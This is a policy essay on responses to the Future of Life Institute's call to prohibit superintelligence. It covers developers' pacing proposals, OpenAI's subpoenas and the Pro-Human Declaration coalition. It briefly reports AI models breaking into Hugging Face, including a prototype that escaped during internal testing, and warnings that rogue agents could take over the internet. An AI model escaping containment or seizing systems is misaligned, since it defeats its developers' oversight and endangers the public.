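The threshold depends heavily on *C*. A government that considered human extinction a thousand times as bad as victory is good would want a mutual stop at any risk above about 0.1%. Tegmark's estimate of 90% is far above that, but Ball's 0.01% is still below it. So two governments could agree about how bad extinction would be and still disagree about whether a moratorium was in their interest, because they had listened to different experts.

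The game leaves out several things that matter. Racing probably makes catastrophe more likely, because companies in a hurry take less care, and this strengthens the case for a treaty. But a government may care more about beating its rival than about a danger it considers remote. The week that Sanders and Casar released their bill, President Xi Jinping was visiting Washington, and Roll Call reported that Trump had told the United Nations, "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Someone who believes that would give *V* a high value. Even if Trump accepted that the risk of catastrophe was 10%, he might still calculate that the United States should race.

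## How did AI developers answer?

The Statement would have required AI companies to stop short of superintelligence, and none of them replied in the first press reports. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) named Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as companies actively pursuing superintelligence but included no comment from them, and neither did Harrison Dupré's report. The best-known early critics, Ball and Krishnan, worked at a think tank and the White House, not at AI companies.

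A developer that endorsed the Statement would have had to give up its stated goal. Opposing it would have meant explaining to a wary public why the developer shouldn't have to wait for their consent. Staying silent carried very little risk, since the Statement had no legal force.

Some remarks from those weeks can be mistaken for replies to the statement. On 21 October 2025, the day before the launch, Amodei said that Anthropic, the Trump administration and leaders across the political spectrum all wanted America to secure "its lead in AI development". Newsio (2025) reported that his remarks followed criticism of Anthropic by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser.

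Two weeks after the launch, OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reports that the company called for global safety standards and testing before deployment, and warned of catastrophe if anyone deployed superintelligence without strong alignment and control. This position resembles the Statement's first condition, but applies to deployment rather than development.

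Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was an internal research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. The prototype escaped during a test inside the company, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records what companies say about extreme risks. In November 2025, it noted that three Google DeepMind leaders had signed the extinction statement, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had told a summit in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing out". It found that Meta's leaders rarely addressed extreme risks and that LeCun had called such concerns "complete B.S." None of these was a response to the Statement, but they make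 it unsurprising that Google and Meta didn't quickly endorse it.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Relations between OpenAI and its critics were already poor. About ten days before the Statement, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety nonprofit Encode, accused OpenAI of legal intimidation. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI had served two subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents or give evidence) in August, one to Encode and one to Calvin personally. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Calvin said that a sheriff had delivered his subpoena to his home, and that OpenAI wanted his communications with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, a state AI transparency law that Encode supported.

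FLI and Ekō, the campaign group that later collected signatures for the Statement, also received subpoenas. They were among at least seven nonprofits that had disclosed subpoenas by 20 October 2025, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*. Recipients and legal experts told The Verge that the subpoenas seemed more like a campaign of intimidation, with real costs, than an attempt to gather evidence.

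OpenAI attributed the subpoenas to its court battle with Elon Musk, who had sued to stop the company's conversion into a more conventional business. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, described them as routine fact-finding for that case. The company's leaders seemed to believe that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were backing its critics, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*. OpenAI has since said on its website that there is evidence the two men coordinated attempts to undermine it.

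OpenAI had some reason to ask who was funding its opponents. Musk gave FLI $10 million for safety research in 2015, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his attempt to block the conversion. But letters to legislators about SB 53 would reveal little about Musk's money and a good deal about a rival lobbying campaign, so the recipients have a much stronger complaint about those requests than about the funding questions. It is less clear how far the company as a whole supported the requests. In Zvi's *OpenAI #15*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, says he suspects that almost nobody working there knew about them.

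OpenAI sent the subpoenas before FLI released the Statement, so they can't be a reply to it. But they show that OpenAI was treating FLI as a possible ally of a hostile litigant when Tegmark was asking Altman to sign.

### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

On 6 November 2025, fifteen days after the Statement, Microsoft announced a team to build superintelligence. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had prevented it from pursuing AGI until shortly before, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Fortune (2025) that the company was now "free to pursue our own superintelligence" while still working with OpenAI. His essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) sets out his plans but doesn't mention the Statement.

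Suleyman promised AI that stays subordinate to people, works within limits and focuses on particular problems, such as medicine and clean energy. He ruled out "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy", and said Microsoft would not put building superintelligence above everything else. He was willing to give up some capability to keep people in control. For example, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Suleyman wanted people to be able to control models in language they understand, rather than in the columns of numbers that models use internally.

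The prohibition the Statement calls for would allow much of this. Suleyman's main example is medical diagnosis. He wrote that a Microsoft system had solved 85% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solved at most about 20%. A system that diagnosed better than every doctor but did nothing else would not be a superintelligence as the preamble defines it, just as a chess program is not. If Microsoft builds only "domain specific" systems like this, it is using "superintelligence" to mean something FLI would call a tool.

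But Suleyman also told Axios that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement (RSI), adding, "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should". Yet in an essay published the same day, he wrote that people would have to keep containing and aligning a self-improving superintelligence forever, and that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how they could guarantee its safety.

The first condition requires scientists in general to agree that superintelligence will be safe. Suleyman asks how certain people can be that they won't lose control and "who makes that assessment", but he doesn't answer the second question. In December 2025 he made a firmer promise, telling Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that "has the potential to run away from us" (*Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence*, 2025). Taken literally, this is stricter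 than the Statement, since scientists might agree that a system will be safe even though it has some potential to escape. In practice, Microsoft would decide for itself whether its system had that potential.

Suleyman comes no closer to meeting the statement's second condition, strong public buy-in. He opens his essay by asking what kind of AI the world really wants, then answers the question himself, ending with a description of humanist superintelligence as "the superintelligence I believe the world wants". He said he welcomed oversight and conversations with the public, but the public would have no way to refuse the technology.

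Albergotti pointed out that Microsoft also has a commercial reason to care about control. Its business customers would be happy with a system of average intelligence and superhuman reliability, because an unpredictable one needs a person to watch it. This makes the promise less of a sacrifice than it sounds, but also more believable, since Microsoft would lose customers by breaking it.

Microsoft followed the essay with a code of conduct in September 2026. The code established a chain of command and constraints on the company's models, according to *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026). By then Suleyman wanted companies to tell "responsible third parties" how capable their models were, which would give outsiders a role in judging safety but not a veto. He was also warier of talk of extinction than many of the Statement's supporters. When Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic,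 put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 10%, Suleyman said this was "not really a helpful frame".

### When did Suleyman sign?

Suleyman did not sign the Statement in October 2025. In March 2026, FLI and its partners published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a longer document that repeats the Statement's demand. By 5 December 2026, the Declaration's website listed Suleyman as a signatory, without giving the date he signed or his reason.

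He came closest to giving a reason in an interview with Axios on 30 November 2026. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) quotes him as saying "if we can't align it we should not build it" and that companies in that position should "stop entirely". That fits the first condition, but he said nothing there about public consent. His signature also does not commit Microsoft to a prohibition.

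His signature is still remarkable, because he runs a team with "superintelligence" in its name. He could defend it by saying that Microsoft is building narrow systems the prohibition doesn't cover. That defence would be hard to sustain if Microsoft is still pursuing recursive self-improvement.

### Warnings, but no stopping point

Through the first half of 2026, other developers asked for more regulation but not for a halt. In February, Altman told a summit in India that early superintelligence might arrive within a couple of years. He called for a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* reported. The agency inspects nuclear sites to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons, but it doesn't stop them from building reactors. Under a similar body for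 AI, development would continue with inspections.

In April, OpenAI published a paper of policy ideas. Even Calvin told Fortune (2026) that it was a real improvement, and he praised its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting. But he pointed out that OpenAI's executives also backed Leading the Future, a political fund that lobbies for policies the AI industry favors. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was its biggest donor.

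In June, Amodei went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposing that the law require tests of the most advanced models and block the release of any that failed.

The developers were divided. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a week in late July when their leaders published competing visions. Amodei repeated his call for mandatory testing, and the next day Zuckerberg argued for making "personal superintelligence" widely available. A few days earlier, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open models, which anyone can download and modify. A company can't recall an open model once people have copies, so any slowdown becomes harder to enforce as these models become more capable.

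### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that systems could then improve faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

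Zvi, who reproduced the text, counted 1,224 signatories the next day. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Zvi thought the only conspicuous absence was SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's xAI.

Support varied widely by company. One estimate, based on a count of signatories and LinkedIn's staff numbers, put it at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. A copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, were anonymous, even though their own bosses had signed or endorsed the letter.

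The letter is much milder than the Statement. Its signatories asked only for the means to slow down later. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that those he had talked to "don't want a pause". Some individual comments were stronger. Leo Gao, the OpenAI employee who had signed the Statement, wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and must coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought governments might soon need a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Supporters and opponents of a ban could thus sign the same letter, much as Moore and Bengio had both signed the Statement.

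Zvi thought this vagueness was deliberate and correct, because a blunter letter would have lost important signatories. Soares complained that the letter opened with AI's potential to create a better future, although experts disagreed about whether its chance of destroying civilisation was 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it at once. Disagreement among scientists would likewise keep the Statement's prohibition in place, but *Pacing the Frontier* treats it only as a reason to prepare.

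Only one OpenAI employee was on the Statement's list at its launch. Many more employees signed in July 2026, partly because the request was milder and their employers endorsed it. OpenAI's recent disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's June research on how much of its own code its models were writing also contributed. These factors explain the change better than the Statement does, though FLI may have made it less embarrassing to talk about slowing down.

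### Ball changes employer

Dean Ball, the Statement's most prominent critic, had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures by then, and he signed the letter. He said he didn't know whether slowing AI would ever be necessary, but that "we need a plan for *how* we will do it if we need to". He thought it would be negligent not to have one.

This is mostly consistent with his earlier position. He had complained that the Statement came without a plan, and *Pacing the Frontier* asks first for the tools to coordinate a slowdown and leaves the decision about whether to use them for later. It is now harder, though, to say that he opposes any coordinated slowdown. The tools he wants could also be used to build the global monopoly that he warned Tegmark about.

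Now that he works at OpenAI, his opponents can easily reply that he is defending his employer's interests, but he made his main criticisms before he joined the company.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026 the chief executives began to call for a slowdown. On 6 September, Pachocki wrote that the idea of racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, Axios reported. Two days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly".

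On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that without pacing, rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it was published, and that Altman agreed before one o'clock. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

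Amodei promised independent evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, on the same terms as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards that would limit the speed of progress. Suleyman told Herrera that laboratories had discussed such evaluators for years but still had to find a neutral third party and decide what it would do.

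The main limit on Amodei's slowdown is China. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead companies in authoritarian countries, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. If the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 still held, Amodei's slowdown could delay American companies by about six months in all, unless China joined it. Scientists might need far longer to work out how to control superintelligence, but under Amodei's limit the companies would speed up again anyway.

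The developers' conduct also lagged behind their words. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters in September that on 28 August, a month after it endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. The endorsement required so little that it didn't commit OpenAI even to trying to slow down. The training run doesn't prove the company insincere, because its executives said they couldn't safely slow down alone.

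After world leaders discussed superintelligence at the United Nations later that month, FLI's Aguirre (*Statement*, 2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

### Two proposals in November

In November 2026, Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

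Blocking training goes well beyond the testing he had proposed in June, because the government could act before a dangerous model existed, and it brings him closer to the Statement. The waiting period is further from the Statement because it would end after ninety days whether or not anyone had learned how to control the stronger model. Safety would therefore depend on the government using its power to block.

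On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could go beyond a limit only by showing it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

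Their suggested yardstick, which came from Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A lower number means better prediction. Perplexity is appealing because a developer can calculate it during training, whereas nobody can easily count the share of all cognitive tasks at which a system beats people.

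Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is an odd measure of how far AI exceeds people, because language models have been better than people at predicting text for years. It is also a poor guide to what a model will do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He thought a limit based on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns tasks by trial and error, because this can make a model more capable without improving its text prediction. Kaplan still offered to cooperate, so the two companies were by then arguing about how to measure a limit rather than whether to have one.

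### How close did they come to the Statement?

The table compares these positions with the Statement. "Not specified" means that the public accounts of a proposal give no answer.

| Position | Does development stop by default? | Who judges safety? | Does the public have a say? | What would restart development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Statement | Yes, before superintelligence | Scientists, by broad consensus | Yes, a veto | Scientific consensus and strong public buy-in |
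| Suleyman's humanist superintelligence | No, but Microsoft promises to stop if it might lose control | Microsoft, with some disclosure to outsiders | No veto | Microsoft's own judgement |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | No | Not specified | Not specified | Nothing would have stopped |
| Amodei's November plan | No, but the government could block risky training | Outside testers, evaluators and the government | Through elections | The end of the wait, or government permission |
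| Altman and Brockman's limits | Yes, at each agreed limit | Not specified | Not specified | Proof of adequate safeguards |

Altman and Brockman come closest on the first point. Their scheme, like the Statement, would require a company to stop at a threshold until it has made a case for safety. Each case would cover only one company's system, which avoids the Statement's problem of lifting the prohibition for everybody at once. But companies would agree on the limits among themselves, so a company that stood to lose from a strict limit would help set it.

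Amodei's plan is stronger on enforcement because it relies on law instead of an agreement between rivals, which might be illegal. Herrera notes that executives have suggested a coordinated slowdown would need the government's consent to avoid breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. The two proposals could be combined by writing OpenAI's limits into Amodei's law.

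All the developers fall well short of the second condition. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that his company wanted democratic processes to decide the pace of progress, and Amodei's plan would give elected officials real power. Voters could influence both indirectly, but under either proposal, a company that had satisfied the officials and testers could develop superintelligence even if most people opposed it.

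This is unsurprising, because a company can work towards a safety test, even a hard one, and perhaps gain an advantage by passing it first. It can do much less about people who refuse its product on any terms, like the 30% who answered "never" in FLI's first poll.

### Regulatory capture

Sacks attributed this caution to regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, often by supporting rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. On 12 September, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election stunt. He used the same phrase about Amodei's November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Trump also dismissed the September warnings, calling doomsday scenarios exaggerated.

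After Ball predicted that the administration would end up making it legally risky for American companies to use Chinese models, Sacks asked whether he, too, was advocating regulatory capture, since OpenAI would benefit. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* reports that Ball then said he was not recommending "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI".

The developers have two main replies. Anthropic answered Sacks in 2025 by pointing out that SB 53, which it had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from most of its requirements. A company trying to crush start-ups would have had little reason to want that exemption. Developers also reply that any company that slows down alone will hand the lead to a less careful rival. Nolan reports that they therefore want the government to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the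 same rules.

The second reply meets Sacks's dare fairly well. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down and Google, Meta and SpaceX didn't, the two most vocal companies would lose ground and the race would continue. Both sincere and cynical executives would be expected to refuse to stop alone, so the refusal doesn't show which they are. Sacks also ignores a middle option, which is to accept outside inspection immediately without slowing down. Amodei promised to do this, and whether the inspectors get real access is a better test of his sincerity than Sacks's dare.

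Some suspicion is still reasonable. Brockman proposed limits on AI after becoming the largest donor to a fund that lobbies for the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford audits and risk assessments far more easily than a new competitor, even if they support the rules for honest reasons. But the waiting period in Amodei's plan would most disadvantage the company with the strongest model, which in November 2026 was probably Anthropic, his own company.

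## Did the coalition hold together after October 2025?

Signatories of the Statement had agreed to a single sentence. Over the following year, many of them had the chance to support 33 detailed principles, a letter to President Trump and a bill in Congress. Several of the best-known signatories, including Bannon, Beck, Rice and Bengio, kept supporting a prohibition in principle, and unions, churches and progressive groups joined them, but there was much less agreement on particular laws.

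### A closed meeting in New Orleans

In early January 2026, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans to talk about AI. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that none of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. The guest list remains private, but the attendees included church leaders, conservative academics, union officials, commentators from Trump's movement and the progressives who had recruited Bernie Sanders to run for president.

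Tegmark sent the invitations, according to participants who spoke to Nguyen. He had also invited one participant, Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's *War Room*, to an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, couldn't attend but helped draft the text. She had been talking to Tegmark for months and had found that her union's rules for AI in schools were close to FLI's views.

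FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who runs FLI's programme on the future of society with AI, told Nguyen that this was deliberate. She had seen corporate views dominate other events because the companies were so large and rich. FLI had included the industry in 2017, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis were among those who endorsed the 23 principles for AI research it published after a conference at Asilomar.

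Javorsky and Allen were both struck by how quickly the New Orleans group agreed. Allen recalled easy agreement that AI alone should not control lethal weapons, that companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment to chatbots, and that AI should not have legal personhood. But FLI had chosen guests who were already unhappy with the industry, and nobody in the room had a commercial reason to object.

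According to Nguyen, 94% of attendees approved even the least popular position in the final text. If all 90 or so voted, about five people did not approve it. That is impressive for such a mixed group, though the figure excludes any proposals that never reached the final text. The share who accepted the whole document could also be lower than 94%, because with up to 6% dissent on each of the 33 principles, the average attendee could have rejected about two of them.

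FLI wrote most of the introduction to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, in which the participants describe themselves, though they may have changed the principles a good deal. A draft is labeled "Draft Preamble by FLI", and long passages match the published version word for word, including the claim that "a remarkably broad coalition rejects this path". But according to FLI's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the coalition wrote the text at several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it.

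### The Pro-Human Declaration

FLI published the Declaration on 4 March 2026, with its 33 principles under five themes.

| Theme | Some of its principles |
|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | An off-switch for powerful systems; no AI designed to resist shutdown |
| Avoiding concentration of power | No AI monopolies; no government bailouts for AI companies |
| Protecting the human experience | Tests of chatbots for harm to mental health before release; labels on AI-generated content |
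| Human agency and liberty | No legal personhood for AI; control over personal data |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | Liability for defects; criminal penalties for some executives |

The first theme of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* includes the Statement's demand with one small change. Scientists must agree that superintelligence "can be done safely and controllably", whereas the Statement says "will be done". FLI returned, perhaps by accident, to the less demanding wording of the Rome appeal.

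Elsewhere the Declaration is stricter than the Statement. One of its principles is that nobody should design AI that can "autonomously self-improve". It is unconditional and would apply to systems far short of superintelligence. Suleyman, who had said that Microsoft was pursuing recursive self-improvement, later signed a document containing this principle too.

The Declaration also covers harms that the Statement did not mention. It would forbid companies to exploit children through emotional attachment, which addresses Joseph Gordon-Levitt's complaint about chatbots. Its ban on AI personhood reflects Benanti's demand that AI never have legal rights.

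Bannon and Rice both signed FLI's March 2026 Declaration, which includes data rights, limits on monopolies and criminal penalties for some executives. This is some evidence that the coalition didn't need a very short text to hold together. But FLI again avoided the questions most likely to divide the signatories. The Declaration doesn't say which government or agency would enforce the prohibition, asks for no treaty, and sets no limit on computing power. Even the agreement on lethal weapons, which Allen remembered as easy, became narrower, since the only weapons the Declaration mentions are weapons of mass destruction.

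### Who endorsed it?

Hardin's list of endorsers includes Bannon, Beck, Rice, Bengio, Russell, Harris, Moore and Kim, all of whom had signed the Statement. Nguyen adds Richard Branson. Neither names Hinton, Wozniak, Mullen or Prince Harry, but both lists are partial, so these four may also be endorsers or may never have been asked.

The new supporters included Ralph Nader and Meredith Whittaker, who heads the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. El Louadi used work by Whittaker and other critics to argue that talk of extinction distracts people from corporate power. Whittaker could endorse the Declaration without dropping that concern, because it never mentions extinction and two of its five themes are about companies' power and liability.

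The organisations came from several political camps:

- **Unions:** the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute.
- **Religious groups:** the Congress of Christian Leaders, which Moore represents, and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association.
- **Progressive and consumer groups:** Progressive Democrats of America and Public Citizen.
- **Family groups:** the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Parents RISE!

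By December 2026, the Declaration's website listed 908 individuals and 313 organisations and still displayed Bengio, Bannon and Rice side by side at the top.

Their reasons differed as much as those of the Statement's signatories. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies told Hardin that Silicon Valley and the federal government were pursuing a "transhumanist project" to replace the human person and the family. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human nature. Alan Minsky, who runs Progressive Democrats of America, complained to Nguyen about wealth inequality and the psychological effects of life online.

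Weingarten gave Nguyen a more practical reason for joining forces. Her union alone could put only limited pressure on legislators, but she thought they would get nervous if several unions, religious organisations and some conservatives made the same demand. Minsky went further and said he couldn't foresee any political opposition to the Declaration, from left or right, but opposition emerged within weeks.

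### What the unions wanted to add

FLI at first told reporters that the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, had signed. According to a correction in Nguyen's article, the signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. The difference matters because the federation represents millions of workers.

Even the institute qualified its support. In a supplemental statement, which FLI published with the Declaration, it supported "the spirit of the Principles" and affirmed the five themes by name, but didn't mention superintelligence. It said that work is essential to human dignity and must be central to any debate about AI, and it refused to accept that AI adoption is inevitable. It then listed eight policies, including stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection, training for workers, and a voice for them in AI research and development.

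The Declaration says that AI's prosperity "should be shared broadly" and that decisions about AI's role in transforming work need democratic support. A free-market conservative can accept both by assuming that prosperity will spread through lower prices and new businesses. Collective bargaining is much harder for that person to accept, which is probably why it is in the supplement and not among the 33 principles.

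The supplement let the institute join without asking conservatives to endorse its programme. It also shows that the shared text commits its signatories to little on jobs, the concern FLI put first in the Statement's preamble. If Congress wrote a law on AI and employment, the institute and many of its conservative partners would presumably take opposite sides.

### Advertising and a partnership in Florida

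At about the same time, FLI launched an advertising campaign aimed at voters, called Protect What's Human, on which it planned to spend up to $8 million. Hardin reports that the campaign began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. All five states were due to elect a US senator that November. FLI could try to make voters care about AI, but as Nguyen points out, it can't endorse candidates because it is a charity under American tax law.

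In March FLI also announced a partnership with Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, who directed state agencies to take part. This gave FLI an ally who, unlike Bannon and Beck, held power in the Republican Party. DeSantis had already proposed a Florida "AI Bill of Rights". Spitfire News reports that it would have stopped children from having accounts with companion chatbots without a parent's consent. The bill passed the state senate, but the house speaker refused to hold a vote.

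The bill would have put two of the coalition's aims, child protection and privacy, in conflict. People can easily endorse both, as the Declaration does, but a legislature has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. To keep children off a chatbot, a company has to know which users are children, and it may ask every adult for identification to find out. Opponents of the bill worried about the resulting databases. Spitfire News reported that at a public meeting in Manhattan whose organisers supported the bill, nearly everyone raised a hand when asked whether mass surveillance concerned them.

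### The charge that the alliance was a fake

The organisers of that Manhattan meeting belonged to Humans First, a campaign group launched in March 2026. It is separate from FLI, but the two have people in common. Allen, who had gone to FLI's meetings, was a senior fellow at Humans First. The group began as a nonpartisan body with a conservative wing under Amy Kremer, a veteran of the Tea Party movement, and a progressive wing under Alexander McCoy, who had organised events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. It asked politicians to refuse money from eleven large AI companies and their biggest investors.

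About half an hour into the meeting, David Sacks shared an essay by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel on social media and called Humans First "a censorship power play". The post drew more than 21 million views, and Musk shared it, calling the essay "troubling", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

Schachtel's charge concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some of its wealthiest supporters have funded a great deal of work on AI risk. In *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a version of the essay on his own site, The Dossier, he argues that effective altruists couldn't sell regulation to conservatives under their own name because their donors are mostly progressives from around San Francisco. He says they therefore built a group that looked like a popular uprising and recruited Allen to make it look conservative.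 "Astroturf", an artificial grass, is American slang for a campaign disguised as the work of ordinary people.

Much of the factual basis is correct. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives the fullest account of how the group began. Two employees of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the extinction statement, incorporated what became Humans First in California in January 2026. The center ran the project at first and lent it money, which Humans First still hadn't repaid by the summer. Kremer wouldn't say how large the loan was.

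By early 2024, the center had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism that is now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is funded largely by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder, so it had little reason to exaggerate these links.

The center's staff also looked for a conservative leader. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Transformer that they asked him and others for names, and that he recommended Kremer. The search fits a wider change of strategy. Over the previous decade, rich donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading universities, think tanks and officials to take AI risk seriously. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that advocates have since turned to the general public.

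### What the charge gets wrong

Schachtel's claim that the operation was secret is weaker. He says the group's website didn't mention the people who founded it, which may well be true. But Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, told NBC News about the center's role and the loan, and an organiser told Spitfire News about the center's role when its reporter asked. A group that wanted to hide its origins would have handled those questions differently. The group should still have put this information on its website and published the size of the loan.

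Allen denied that anyone had recruited him as a front. "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," he told NBC News, adding that he had worked on the subject for years. Transformer reports that he was already summing up his beliefs as "Humans First" in May 2025, before his talks with the center about a new group began that summer, which supports his account. He thought the people he calls "doomers" exaggerated the danger, but that their warnings could still inspire a movement. This sounds more like an alliance between people with overlapping aims than a deception.

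The charge is even weaker against the Statement. Bannon and Beck signed it in October 2025, about three months before Humans First was incorporated. Schachtel says they signed "the founding document", but he means the Declaration, which belongs to FLI, a different organisation. He also concedes that their doubts about AI may be genuine, and writes that the coalition's architects "didn't build these views. They harvested them." That describes most campaigns. Trade unions and churches also find people who already agree with them and give them something to sign.

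Schachtel also does not show that the aim was censorship. He argues that regulators could stretch the word "safety" to suppress opinions they dislike. They could, but Humans First's main demand in March was about political donations, and the letter it organised in May was about biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and the manipulation of financial markets.

The center replied that "the less influence" effective altruism has on AI safety, "the better". That reply distances the center from the movement but doesn't answer the complaint that its employees set up a group and then asked conservatives to lead part of it.

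Later versions of the charge were less careful. The Bull Moose Project, a group that supports Trump's agenda, put the effective altruists' spending at $5.9 billion over six years, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). That total includes many kinds of charitable grants and political causes, so it is a poor measure of how much money went into AI campaigns, let alone into Humans First. The Daily Wire described Humans First's "nonpartisan" label as a retreat from its "America First" position, but the nonpartisan position came first.

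Some critics accused the protesters of being fake. A Republican consultant claimed, apparently wrongly, that Humans First had published an AI-generated photograph of a crowd. A reporter from Transformer went to one of the group's protests in New Jersey and found more than 30 people in heavy rain and wildfire smoke. They included Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties. Most knew almost nothing about Humans First, and the local organiser learned about Kremer's past from a journalist that day.

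Those protesters were real people with real complaints, and they had come to stop a data centre near their homes. Their protest is good evidence that people are angry at AI companies without any help from Moskovitz's money, but it does little to show that they want a prohibition on superintelligence.

The critics had their own interests. Musk runs an AI developer, and Sacks is a venture capitalist who was then setting White House policy on AI. They could still be right about the funding, but it is strange for them to treat money as proof of bad faith on only one side when the industry was also paying for lobbying and election campaigns.

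FLI's part in the wider alliance is easier to judge because FLI was open about it. It chose the guests for the New Orleans meeting, drafted at least part of the text, commissioned the poll and paid for the advertisements. The coalition was therefore organised from above, by people who worry about superintelligence more than most Americans do, but the signatories knew that FLI was asking and could refuse. Nobody yet knows how much of the alliance would survive if FLI stopped paying for the meetings.

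### Humans First splits in two

The attack did succeed in one respect. About a month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First gave up its nonpartisan structure and became an organisation of "grassroots conservatives", chaired by Kremer. The progressive wing began to form a separate group, and McCoy later left it.

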